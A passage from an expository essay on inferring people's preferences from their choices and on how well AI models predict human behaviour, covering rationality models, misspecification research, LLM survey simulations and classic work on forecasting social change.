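P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / [sum over every option b of exp(β × U(b))]

P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a. U(a) is the option's *utility*, meaning how much the person wants what it leads to. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The sum covers every option the person could have chosen, including a, and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

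The parameter β (beta) measures how reliably a person picks what they prefer. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option (Chan, Critch and Dragan, *Human irrationality*, 2021). The rule therefore allows for mistakes, but only random ones, which become rarer as the difference in value between the options grows.

The formula is simpler with two options. The *odds* of a choice are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. Under this rule, the natural logarithm of the odds, or *log odds*, equals β times the difference in utility between the two options.

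### Ten invitations

Suppose a woman receives ten party invitations and declines eight. The odds of declining are 8 to 2, or 4, and the log odds are ln 4, about 1.39. With β = 1, an AI that uses the rule infers that staying at home is worth 1.39 more to her than going out, so if it were trying to help her, it would start declining invitations for her.

Now suppose she is shy, and shyness adds 2 to the log odds of declining, whatever she thinks of the party. Her preference for staying at home is then 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, which means she would rather go. Without the shyness, she would decline only about 35% of the time. A considerate assistant would help her find someone to go with.

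The same ten answers support opposite advice, and more answers of the same kind won't show which advice is right. If she declines 80 invitations out of 100, the log odds of declining are still 1.39. Checking the AI's predictions won't reveal a mistake either, because she would decline 80% of the time under either explanation.

A wrong value of β would be a less serious problem here than her shyness, which always pushes her in the same direction. With β = 2, the AI would halve its estimate to about 0.69 and still conclude that she prefers staying at home. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that misjudging how randomly a person acts amounts to rescaling the reward function.

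A different kind of invitation might help. Suppose a friend offers to walk in with her, and this reduces the effect of shyness from 2 to 0.5. If she wants to go, her log odds of declining fall to −0.11, so she will accept slightly more than half the time. If she prefers to stay at home, she will probably go on declining. But even if she starts accepting, the AI has to assume that the friend eased her shyness and didn't just make the party more fun.

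### A planner and a reward function

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the difficulty remains even if the AI can run every such experiment. The proof assumes that the AI already knows the person's *policy*, a complete description of what the person would do in every possible situation.

They treat the policy as the product of two things. One is the reward function, R, which contains what the person wants. The other is the *planner*, p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. Feeding the reward function into the planner gives the policy, π:

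p(R) = π

A planner and a reward function are *compatible* if together they produce the person's actual policy. The AI sees only the policy and has to work out which compatible pair is the real one.

The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. The woman might love parties or hate them, or she might care only about the number of spoons in her kitchen and be very bad at collecting them.

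An AI that acts without knowing what a person wants can do great harm. Its *regret* is how much less value its policy achieves for the person than the best possible policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the AI does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. The AI cannot rule out that the person has that reward function.

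Results like this usually lose their sting once one prefers simpler explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then describe three degenerate pairs that are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

- The person wants nothing. The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner just carries out the policy.
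- The person's only wish is to do exactly what she does. Each action in her policy earns 1, every other action earns 0, and the planner takes whatever pays most at that moment.
- The person hates everything she does. Each action in her policy earns −1, every other action earns 0, and the planner always picks the worst.

Given the policy, each of these pairs of a planner and a reward function takes only a few more lines of code. No pair that fits the policy can be much shorter than the policy itself, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. So a preference for short programs gives the AI no reason to reject these pairs.

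A designer could forbid these three by hand, but a more troubling pair would survive. It reverses both halves of the pair that any sensible observer would choose, so the person wants the opposite of everything she seemed to want, and her planner pursues the opposite of whatever goal it receives. The two reversals cancel, so her behaviour is unchanged, and the program is barely longer. An AI that accepted this explanation in the flooded river town would conclude that the family wants to drown and boards the bus only because it acts against its own wants, so the AI would try to help them drown.

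Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so an AI looking for simplicity would prefer the absurd explanations. They reason that a sensible pair has to contain facts about bias that the policy does not settle. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair must specify how much of the price someone would pay for chocolate is due to bias and how much is due to liking chocolate. People's judgements about such things vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions.

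This part of the argument is weaker. Critics point out that a complicated pair could still be the simplest way to generate complicated behaviour. They add that similar reasoning would count against physics, where a list of everything that happens could replace the laws of nature. The first objection seems right and leaves the conjecture open, but it doesn't help an AI choose between the sensible pair and its reversal, which are about equally simple. The comparison with physics is less convincing, since physicists can test rival laws by their predictions, whereas all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour.

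Armstrong and Mindermann say the AI needs *normative assumptions* about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which nobody can derive from observation alone. They compare this to David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts about what is. People interpret one another all the time, and their interpretations often agree, so they must share many such assumptions. Hardly anyone would dispute the assumption that people rarely want to drown, though some quiet people would dispute the assumption that shyness keeps people from what they want and is not itself what they want.

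Knowing how a person reaches a decision can also help reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only an unlikely pair of tens could beat, but Bob is betting as if he had them. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. She makes the same move in both cases, although she wants to win the hand in the first and lose it in the second.

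If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she computed her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if the labels on the program's parts were accurate. We can't check a person this way because a human brain has no labels.

### When the human model is slightly wrong

In practice, designers do make assumptions about the planner, usually the exponential rule. These assumptions about how people choose are almost always wrong, which makes the result a *misspecified human model*. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, tested whether small errors in the assumptions lead to only small errors in the inferred wishes, and obtained one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

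The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal. Hong and colleagues prove that for any model of a person, any record of actions and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that margin of the model in every situation, but whose reward function is very far from the one the AI infers. The squared error is more than half of the largest possible.

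The proof uses a contrived person who behaves as the model expects except at the exact actions in the record, which they favour enormously over almost identical ones. For example, they might strongly prefer pressing the pedal to 41.37% over pressing it to 41.38%. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely in practice, which seems fair.

The encouraging result is an upper limit on the error:

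average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average error of the human model

Hong and colleagues measure the model's error by comparing the probabilities it gives to each action with the person's real ones, averaged over the situations the person actually encounters. The positive constant c comes from their main assumption, *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, as the reward for something keeps rising, an action that has become less attractive never becomes attractive again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, better chocolate won't make them switch to vanilla. Many natural ways of choosing satisfy this condition, though a simple navigation problem in the paper violates it. When the condition holds, halving the model's error halves the limit on the error in the reward.

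But the limit also assumes that a single reward function explains the behaviour best, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Hong and colleagues also calculate the model's error using the person's true reward function, so nobody can measure that error from behaviour alone. The shy woman's true preference is −0.61. Given that number, a model without shyness would predict that she declines 35% of her invitations. She actually declines 80%, so the model's error is large. But an AI that doesn't know the true number would fit the model to her record, infer a preference of 1.39 and predict that she declines 80%. Because that prediction matches her record, the AI would detect no error.

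The experiments in the same paper support the encouraging result. In some, simulated people walked across a grid with patches of lava, and the AI had to infer how much they valued a distant goal compared with a smaller prize on the way. Some of these people were overconfident about where their next step would take them, and others were short-sighted. In a video game called Lunar Lander, the AI had to infer the position of a landing pad from how a simulated pilot flew. In both settings, small errors in the AI's model of the human went with small errors in the inferred reward.

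The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity, and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. At first the AI's model assumed a nearly perfect pilot. As the researchers brought the model closer to how these people flew, the AI's estimate of the landing pad's position improved. This is good evidence that better human models help when a person's goal is a single number that the experimenters already know, but much weaker evidence that they help when there is no known answer to check the AI's estimate against.

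A small error in the reward function can also have large effects when the AI acts on it. Hong and colleagues give no limit on the resulting harm, because some environments greatly magnify small disagreements between the true reward and the inferred one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that a reward learned for a language model can predict people's existing ratings well and still be unreliable for the unusual answers that an optimiser seeks out. Similarly, a town's AI that searches thousands of evacuation plans is bound to consider some that nobody has tried, and its record of people's behaviour is least informative about those.

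### Options people never had, and mistakes that help

The sum in the exponential rule covers every option the person could have chosen, so the AI has to know what those options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shop with two packets of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, while the other is cheaper and plainer but contains more nuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

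An AI might make the same mistake about the woman in the flood who won't leave her bedridden father. The county's database lists a minibus with a ramp, so the AI counts it as an offer she turned down, even though she has never heard of it.

Freedman and colleagues simulated many errors of this sort. Most made no difference to what the robot did, but a few were disastrous. In one, a simulated person had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of the person's options contained that route and several others that were shorter and had less lava, so it concluded that the person liked long routes and lava. The class of errors that includes this one had an average regret about nine times that of the next worst class.

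Other errors did no harm on average. If the person would make the same choice from either of two lists of options, and the robot is equally likely to mistake either list for the other, the losses from one mistake exactly cancel the gains from the other. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options rather than too few. That may be the better policy overall, although the robot in the peanut example went wrong by assuming too many.

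People's mistakes can even make their wishes easier to infer, provided the AI knows what kind of mistakes they make. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic. The drivers who planned furthest ahead merged similarly whether or not they cared about speed, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about which of four reward functions they had. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed swerved off the road to overtake, while the other short-sighted drivers merged. The most short-sighted drivers' behaviour gave about half the information needed to identify their reward function.

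Random mistakes can be informative too. If the woman with the invitations always did what she preferred, she would decline all ten whether she slightly preferred staying home or dreaded parties. Because she sometimes chooses against her preference, how often she refuses is some evidence of how strong that preference is.

But the AI has to know how the person goes wrong. In these simulations, treating a consistent bias as random error was sometimes worse than ignoring people's behaviour and keeping the AI's initial guess. When the AI correctly assumed that people were short-sighted but misjudged the degree, it often still did much better than with the standard rule. For the woman with the invitations, this suggests that recognising her shyness at all matters more than knowing whether it adds 2 or 1.5, though an AI that put the figure at 1 would still give the wrong advice.

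### Recent attempts to correct the model

Developers also use the exponential rule when they train chatbots on people's comparisons of two answers. They fit a reward function that explains the choices, and usually give β the same value for every comparison, as if people were equally reliable on every question. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) instead use a language model to estimate how likely it is that a known bias influenced each choice. They lower β when a bias seems likely, so that the comparison counts for less.

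The test used questions designed to trigger about 30 such biases, and deliberately labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. A small language model trained on these labels with a fixed β gave the right answer less than 2% of the time. With a varying β it was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any of this training. The benefit depended heavily on how well the judge detected each bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β version for biases the judge detected reliably, but hardly at all for those where it did little better than chance.

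These are large gains, but the questions had right answers and the biased labels were artificial. There is no answer key for whether the woman wants to go to parties. Lowering β also only makes the AI give less weight to her refusals, and can't turn them into evidence that she would like to go. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a machine decide which of people's stated preferences to discount risks paternalism, but reply that they do so only in situations where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally.

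Some preferences don't fit the exponential rule at any value of β. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers in which people usually prefer c to b, b to d, and d to c. No set of scores can reproduce this circle. If a developer fits scores anyway, the fitted scores are higher on average for one group of answers, even though a measure computed directly from people's choices is higher for the other group.

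Other researchers try to model the cause of the mistakes. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes some irrational behaviour to imperfect memory. However, it assumes that the person and the AI both know how their environment works, and its memory model is probably too simple to describe real people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that much earlier work treats a person's way of choosing as fixed. But it can change, as when a woman who has just moved to town declines many invitations in her first winter and hardly any in her second, without wanting company any more than before.

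Researchers can also estimate wishes and decision-making flaws together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for language models and found that a joint estimate predicted new choices better than an estimate of preferences alone. That is a good reason to include the flaws, but better predictions don't establish that the method has correctly separated them from the wishes. Someone who turns down invitations may want to go but be too shy, or may prefer to stay at home, and both explanations predict the refusals equally well.

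### What speech and human text can add

The common-sense reply is that nobody really thinks the family on the bus wants to drown. People share a psychology and talk about what they want, and language models are trained on their writing, which includes many characters who fear drowning and quite a few who stay at home and regret it.

This reply resolves much of the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about what follows from behaviour without further assumptions, and a model trained on human text learns many of the assumptions that people use to interpret each other. Writing is itself behaviour, so someone still has to decide that the AI should treat what people write about motives as a guide to their motives. That decision is modest, and it is enough to rule out the degenerate pairs. It helps less with the invitations, because human writing describes many shy people who long for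 company and many contented people who make polite excuses.

Models trained on text also learn people's misconceptions about one another. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of GPT-4o and other models with a large set of real human decisions. The models predicted that people would act much more like someone who weighs each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the best average than they really did. People tend to make the same assumption when they interpret others, and the models' interpretations correlated highly with theirs. As Liu and colleagues put it, the models had learned how people expect others to act rather than how people do act. These models are now old, but newer ones could have the same problem, because a model that imitates human judgement better also reproduces its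 errors.

Later training can introduce another distortion. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions of the same models trained further to give answers people approve of. The task was to predict 10,050 human decisions in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. The base model's predictions were closer to what people did in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

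The result reversed in one-off games and in choices between lotteries, where the further-trained models usually did better. They also did better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this training shifts a model towards predicting conduct that people endorse. Such predictions work reasonably well until the players have a history and begin to return favours or take revenge. The comparisons record only which model did better, not by how much, so they don't show that the further-trained models were useless. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) supports the concern with a mathematical argument that optimising for what people prefer makes a model cover less of real human behaviour. A developer could avoid some of this problem by keeping a base model for prediction and using the further-trained one for conversation.

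An AI might also fill gaps in its knowledge by assuming that people want what it would choose in their place. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust this assumption. In a laboratory task, people and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either settled on a single solution and kept using it or performed surprisingly poorly, and copies of the same model varied little. The task was artificial, but the results suggest that asking people what they want is better than relying on what a model would choose.

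The AI could ask the woman why she keeps declining. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) treats conversation as a rich source of evidence about goals, and describes a system that lists a person's possible goals and revises their probabilities as the person talks. But it also draws on research showing that people partly construct their preferences while someone is eliciting them, so a leading question might create the preference the AI was trying to discover. If she answers, "I'd love to, but I'm tired," the AI still can't tell whether she is shy or contented, because both kinds of people say that.

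Still, a good conversation with a woman who has refused ten invitations can reveal motives that her refusals don't. She might mention that she twice got as far as the host's front door and then went home. To decide whether to believe her, the AI would have to make some assumptions about honesty and embarrassment, as people do every day. It would also have to decide whether she wants help overcoming her shyness or is happy to stay shy, and it could ask her.

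## How well human behaviour can be predicted, and why predictions fail in unexpected events

An AI can ask one person about her motives, but an AI writing a flood warning for twenty thousand people can't interview them all first, so it has to predict how they will react. Language models are surprisingly good at forecasting the average result of an experiment, but much worse at predicting what a particular person thinks or how public opinion will change. Human experts are also poor at predicting social change, and more data of the usual kind wouldn't remove all the causes.

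### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence comes from a study that Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants in total. In such an experiment, researchers divide people into groups at random, show each group a different text and ask everyone the same questions. The *treatment effect* is the difference between two groups' average answers. For example, if people who read about flood deaths rate their willingness to evacuate at 6.5 out of 10 on average, and people who read about something else rate it at 6.0, the effect is 0.5. The 70 experiments produced 469 such effects.

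The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 predict the effects by simulating participants' answers. They gave it the text, the question, the answer scale and a profile of an invented person, and it estimated how that person would answer. The profile covered age, education, ethnicity, gender, political party and general outlook, according to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, an article in the German newspaper taz. The researchers repeated the process for a representative range of people, averaged the answers for each text and subtracted one average from another, as they would with real participants.

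The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across a slightly different set of 476 effects. A correlation of 1 would mean that predicted and real effects lay on a straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. GPT-4 did about as well as the pooled guesses of human forecasters.

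Many of these studies appeared only after GPT-4's training data ended, and the correlation stayed high for those that nobody had published or posted by then. So GPT-4 had learned something about how Americans respond to texts that also applied to texts it had never seen, and was not only remembering published results.

GPT-4 was much worse at judging how large the effects would be. Its estimates were around twice the real size, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Predictions can correlate highly with the real effects and still be too large. Suppose three flood warnings would persuade 2%, 4% and 6% of the people who intend to stay to leave, and an AI predicts 4%, 8% and 12%. The correlation is perfect, and the AI has picked the best warning. But if 1,000 people intend to stay, officials will expect 120 of them to leave when only 60 do, and will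 have too few boats for the 940 who remain.

Human forecasters also overestimated the effects, according to taz. If the predicted effects are always about twice the real ones, halving every prediction would correct the error, but nobody knows whether that would work in a situation quite unlike these experiments.

GPT-4's predictions also correlated less strongly with the results of a second collection, of 15 *megastudies* with 606 effects, though still about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. A megastudy tests many interventions against one another on a very large number of people. Some of these were field studies, in which researchers record what people do in their ordinary lives and not just how they answer a survey. People's actions may be harder to predict than their answers. Megastudies also tend to compare many similar interventions, which are difficult to rank.

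GPT-4 was more than three years old when the *Nature* study appeared, so the results probably understate what current models could do on the same task. Bickley says that combining GPT-4's predictions with people's was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that the two made partly different mistakes. He also warns that a system may predict responses well without understanding what produces them. That warning matters more for predicting what will happen when circumstances change than for choosing between two leaflets.

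### Averages and individuals

A predicted average can be right even when the prediction for nearly every individual is wrong. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested how well four language models, ranging from a small version of Llama to Claude Sonnet 4.6, could predict individual people's survey answers. They used ten questions from the General Social Survey, which tracks American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. The models predicted each respondent's answers from a few facts such as age, sex and education.

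The percentage of correct answers would mean little by itself, because two people of the same age, sex and party often disagree. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore compared the models with a lookup table, which gives the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics, and with standard statistical methods trained on the survey data. On American attitudes, the language models at best tied with the lookup table and did worse than the statistical methods. On values across countries, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. Using larger models did not close these gaps.

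One reason is that the models exaggerated how much a person's group determines their opinions. Politics explains about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but in the worst case, a model answered as though it explained about 67%. Such stereotypes can lead to bad decisions. Using the models to choose which part of the public a campaign should target would have led the researchers to pick the wrong part in 50 to 72% of cases.

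A few demographic facts describe a person only thinly, so the test doesn't show what a model could do with a fuller description. In 2026 Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, built a "digital twin" for each of several thousand members of its survey panel, according to its *Methodology* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 answered three recent surveys as each twin, using an extended profile of the real person. Pew's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports that, across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points. On about 28% of the questions, the average difference was more than 15 points.

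The twins also agreed with one another too much. For example, Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98% of the twins said China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real Americans. Nearly a fifth of the real people weren't sure.

How much a model knows also varies greatly from question to question. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) measures this with an *equivalent sample size*, the number of real observations a standard statistical method needs to predict as well as the language model. Using an American household survey, Gao and colleagues estimated it at about 20 people for hourly wages and about 600 for home ownership. A council that had judged its AI by its predictions of home ownership would be far too confident in its predictions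 of wages, and would not know how many interviews it would take to match the AI on fear of looters.

These failures are consistent with the *Nature* study. To predict a treatment effect, a model only has to estimate which text will move people more. The effect is a difference between groups, so errors about how people felt to begin with partly cancel. The town's AI has to estimate both how people feel to begin with and how a warning will change that. It may choose the best of ten warnings for the shopkeeper's street and still be wrong about what the shopkeeper will do.

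### How opinions change

A model can also miss changes in public opinion. In February 2025, 47% of Americans approved of Donald Trump's performance as president. Approval fell to 37% by January 2026 and 34% by April, but Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that the digital twins put it at 46% both times. The twins were almost exactly right about Democrats. The change had come among Republicans, whose approval fell to 69% while their twins' approval stayed at 88%.

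An AI with access to the news could have corrected the error by looking up the latest poll. But this depends on someone continuing to poll people, and during a fast-moving event there may be no recent poll. The AI would then have to work out from events how people's views were changing.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested predictions of human behaviour with data from America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 registered voters received balanced briefing papers and discussed five areas of policy. Before and after the event, the voters rated statements about people who disagreed with them, including one that those people weren't thinking clearly. Their hostility fell by an average of 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

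In the simulated version, a language model played each voter using 13 of the voter's characteristics and answered the same questions before and after reading the briefing. GPT-5.1 gave plausible opinions beforehand, but after the briefing its simulated voters became 0.50 points *more* hostile, a mistake it made with Democrats, Republicans and independents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, opinions moved in the right direction but five to seven times too far, and with DeepSeek V3 they hardly moved.

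Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about unrelated subjects such as chess, gardening and the history of pasta. The characters played by GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash became 0.75 points less hostile to their opponents. Arguments about immigration can't explain this change, so even movement in the right direction doesn't show that a model is responding to what it has read. Wali and Tayyab explain the results with the real briefing by suggesting that political content makes the model fall back on its stereotype of a partisan. The hostility result is based on five questions, and the comparison with real voters is a little unfair to the models, because the real voters talked to one another while the simulated ones in the main test only read.

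A more recent test included discussion. In 2017 a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among those who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming before they received any information, 59.3% after they had studied the question, and 59.2% after a three-day discussion. The panel recommended finishing the reactors.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, built 498 simulated citizens from the records of real respondents. Six language models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each played all 498. Before the simulated citizens received any information, between 29% and 89% of them supported resuming construction, depending on the model. They then read summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six. The debates were lively and respectful, and by the end a majority favoured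 halting construction under all six models.

The debates had little effect on the final results. In a control condition, each simulated citizen saw only its own earlier remarks, and the final results differed from those of the debates by at most nine percentage points. Jang and colleagues also showed the citizens an argument against their position and varied its supposed source. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own. Fewer switched when it was attributed to another participant than when no source was given.

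Each simulated citizen had only five personal details, and the real session had experts and moderators, so some difference was to be expected. Ignorance of the outcome doesn't explain why the simulated citizens voted against resuming, because all six models correctly recalled the real panel's recommendation to resume when the researchers asked them directly. A future AI may do better by forecasting directly than by simulating conversations, but for a new reactor it will have no past outcome to recall.

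### The record of human forecasters

An AI's predictions of human behaviour should be compared with people's, because failing at something no person can do doesn't make it socially weak. The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of social scientists, provided human results for this comparison in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023).

In the first of two tournaments, which began in spring 2020, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts of how American society would change month by month over the following year. The forecasts covered subjects that social scientists often study, such as life satisfaction, the mood of social media posts, political polarisation, support for the two main parties, and racial and gender bias. Each team received more than three years of monthly data on its subject. Six months later, the organisers supplied new data and held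 a second tournament, with 120 teams and 546 forecasts.

The organisers compared these forecasts with simple statistical methods. One predicted that each month would match the historical average, another that it would match the month before, and a third extended a straight line through the past data. They also combined forecasts from 802 members of the American public. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than the simple methods or the public's combined forecasts.

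Teams were more accurate when they had expertise in the subject, included people from several disciplines, used simpler models and based their predictions on past data. Simple models probably helped because they leave less room for speculation. Someone with an elaborate theory of loneliness can easily explain why a lockdown should make life satisfaction collapse. A forecaster who mostly extends the previous trend will miss a real collapse but avoid predicting ones that never happen.

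A companion study, *On the accuracy, media representation, and public perception of psychological scientists' judgments of societal change* (Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues, 2023), looked at quicker judgments. In spring 2020, the researchers asked 717 behavioural scientists and 394 other Americans whether various social and psychological measures would rise or fall during the pandemic. They checked the answers against data from six months and a year later. The scientists did about as well as chance and no better than the public. Those who said they were experts on a subject did no better on it.

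Six months into the pandemic, the researchers asked scientists and members of the public what had already changed. The scientists' answers were again no better than chance. They were wrong about changes they had just lived through, so the uncertainty of the future, which is part of what makes forecasting hard, can't explain these errors. In another survey, however, the public expected psychologists to predict social change better than most other scientists.

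Expertise helped in the tournaments but not here, perhaps because the tournament teams had data and time to use it. Asking people whether they are experts is also a crude way to measure expertise. Either way, an AI that mispredicts a pandemic may understand people as well as a good psychologist does, but its mistakes would be just as harmful to a town that acted on them.

### No comparable past cases

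A human model can learn from data how something affects behaviour only if that thing varied in the data. Suppose the river town has records of thirty floods, and the phone network worked in all of them. The records can show how age, distance from the river and the wording of a warning affect who leaves, but not what people do when the network fails. One model may predict that people will then wait at home for news, and another that they will follow their neighbours. Both fit the records equally well, and records of thirty more floods with working phones wouldn't help to choose between them.

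In 2020, psychologists had no data on modern societies that closed their schools and offices for months. They could compare the lockdowns with the influenza of 1918, winters at polar research stations or the aftermath of a terrorist attack, but these comparisons lead to different predictions. Choosing one requires knowing which features of the situation matter. Hutcherson and colleagues examined 719 statements that psychologists made in the media and found that many of the psychologists spoke outside their own field and justified their predictions by intuition, rules of thumb and analogy.

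Language models can predict people's answers more accurately when they have been trained on similar cases. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) gathered 2.9 million answers from over 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. They trained language models further on some of the experiments and tested them on others. On experiments not used in training, their best model's predictions matched the real spread of answers 26% better than before this training. The improvement was 71% when the training had included other conditions from the same experiment.

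Training a model on human answers clearly improves its predictions, even for new experiments. But all 210 experiments came from one American research programme, which recruits similar participants and asks its questions in similar ways. A flood that cuts off the phones differs more from past floods than these experiments differ from each other.

### People who respond to the policy

Some predictions fail because somebody acts on them. The economist Robert Lucas made this point in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and economists call it the *Lucas critique*. Patterns in past behaviour reflect what people expected at the time. A new policy changes what people expect, so it can break the pattern its designers relied on.

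One of his examples was the relation between inflation and unemployment. In the 1960s, many economists thought that a government could get lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, because the two had moved in opposite directions in the past. A simple equation shows what can go wrong:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If prices rise faster than people expected, firms find labour cheap and hire more. Suppose everyone has long expected inflation of 2%. An economist who looks only at past data then finds a reliable rule: unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation, with both rates in per cent. Unemployment is 5% when inflation is 2%, and 4% when inflation is 4%, so the government decides to keep inflation at 4% permanently.

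Higher inflation lowers unemployment for a while, until workers and firms notice and come to expect 4%. The gap between actual and expected inflation then falls to zero, unemployment returns to 5%, and inflation stays at 4%. The rule described the old data perfectly. It failed because expected inflation had never changed in those data, so nobody could see that the rule depended on it.

The town's AI could make the same mistake with boats. Suppose that 5% of residents stayed at home in past floods. The AI advises the council to buy enough boats to fetch 5%, and the council announces the purchase. Some residents who used to leave now expect a boat to fetch them if the water gets high. In the next flood 12% stay, and the boats can't reach them all. The AI might have foreseen this if it had understood that people left because they expected no one to come for them, but it couldn't have foreseen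 it from the percentage alone.

Lucas's argument is a reason not to trust a pattern merely because it has been reliable, when the plan is to change something that may have kept it reliable. A policy may still change behaviour too little to matter. Many people won't have heard about the boats, for example, and others would leave anyway.

### Preferences that people hide

The Lucas critique concerns people whose expectations change. In other cases, what people want hardly changes, but they suddenly stop hiding it. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran used this idea to explain the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments.

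On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany. A month later the Berlin Wall opened. Hardly anyone had foreseen this, even among the people who brought it about. Kuran cites a survey of East Germans taken a few months afterwards. In it, 76% said the revolution had totally surprised them, 5% said they had expected it, and 18% said they had expected it but not so fast.

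Kuran's explanation is *preference falsification*, expressing a wish or opinion in public that differs from the one held in private. He borrows an example from the Czech writer and dissident Václav Havel, in which a greengrocer puts a sign in his window calling on the workers of the world to unite. The greengrocer doesn't care about the workers, but he puts up the sign because everyone does and because refusing could get him into trouble. His neighbours see it, conclude that he at least accepts the government, and put up signs of their own.

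An AI that took the sign at face value would have predicted the greengrocer's behaviour correctly on every working day for twenty years. Similarly, the AI that thinks the shy woman prefers staying at home predicts her behaviour correctly. A frightened greengrocer starts to behave differently from a loyal one only when the danger lessens. By then thousands of greengrocers may be taking down their signs at once, each encouraged by the others.

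Surveys don't reveal opposition to a government if people are afraid to admit it to the interviewer. Books written after a revolution are also unreliable, because, as Kuran observes, people then have reasons to exaggerate how much they opposed the old government. A language model trained on those accounts may learn that discontent had been obvious all along, and so may predict that the next revolution will also follow visible discontent.

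Kuran's theory makes the surprise understandable. But if people hide their private opinions, almost any calm country might be close to a revolution, and it is hard to tell from the theory which ones are. The theory is still a reason to give less weight to public loyalty where disloyalty is dangerous, and someone could have used it that way in 1988.

### A crowd of one hundred

The timing might have been unpredictable even if people had been completely honest. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using the example of an imaginary crowd that may or may not riot.

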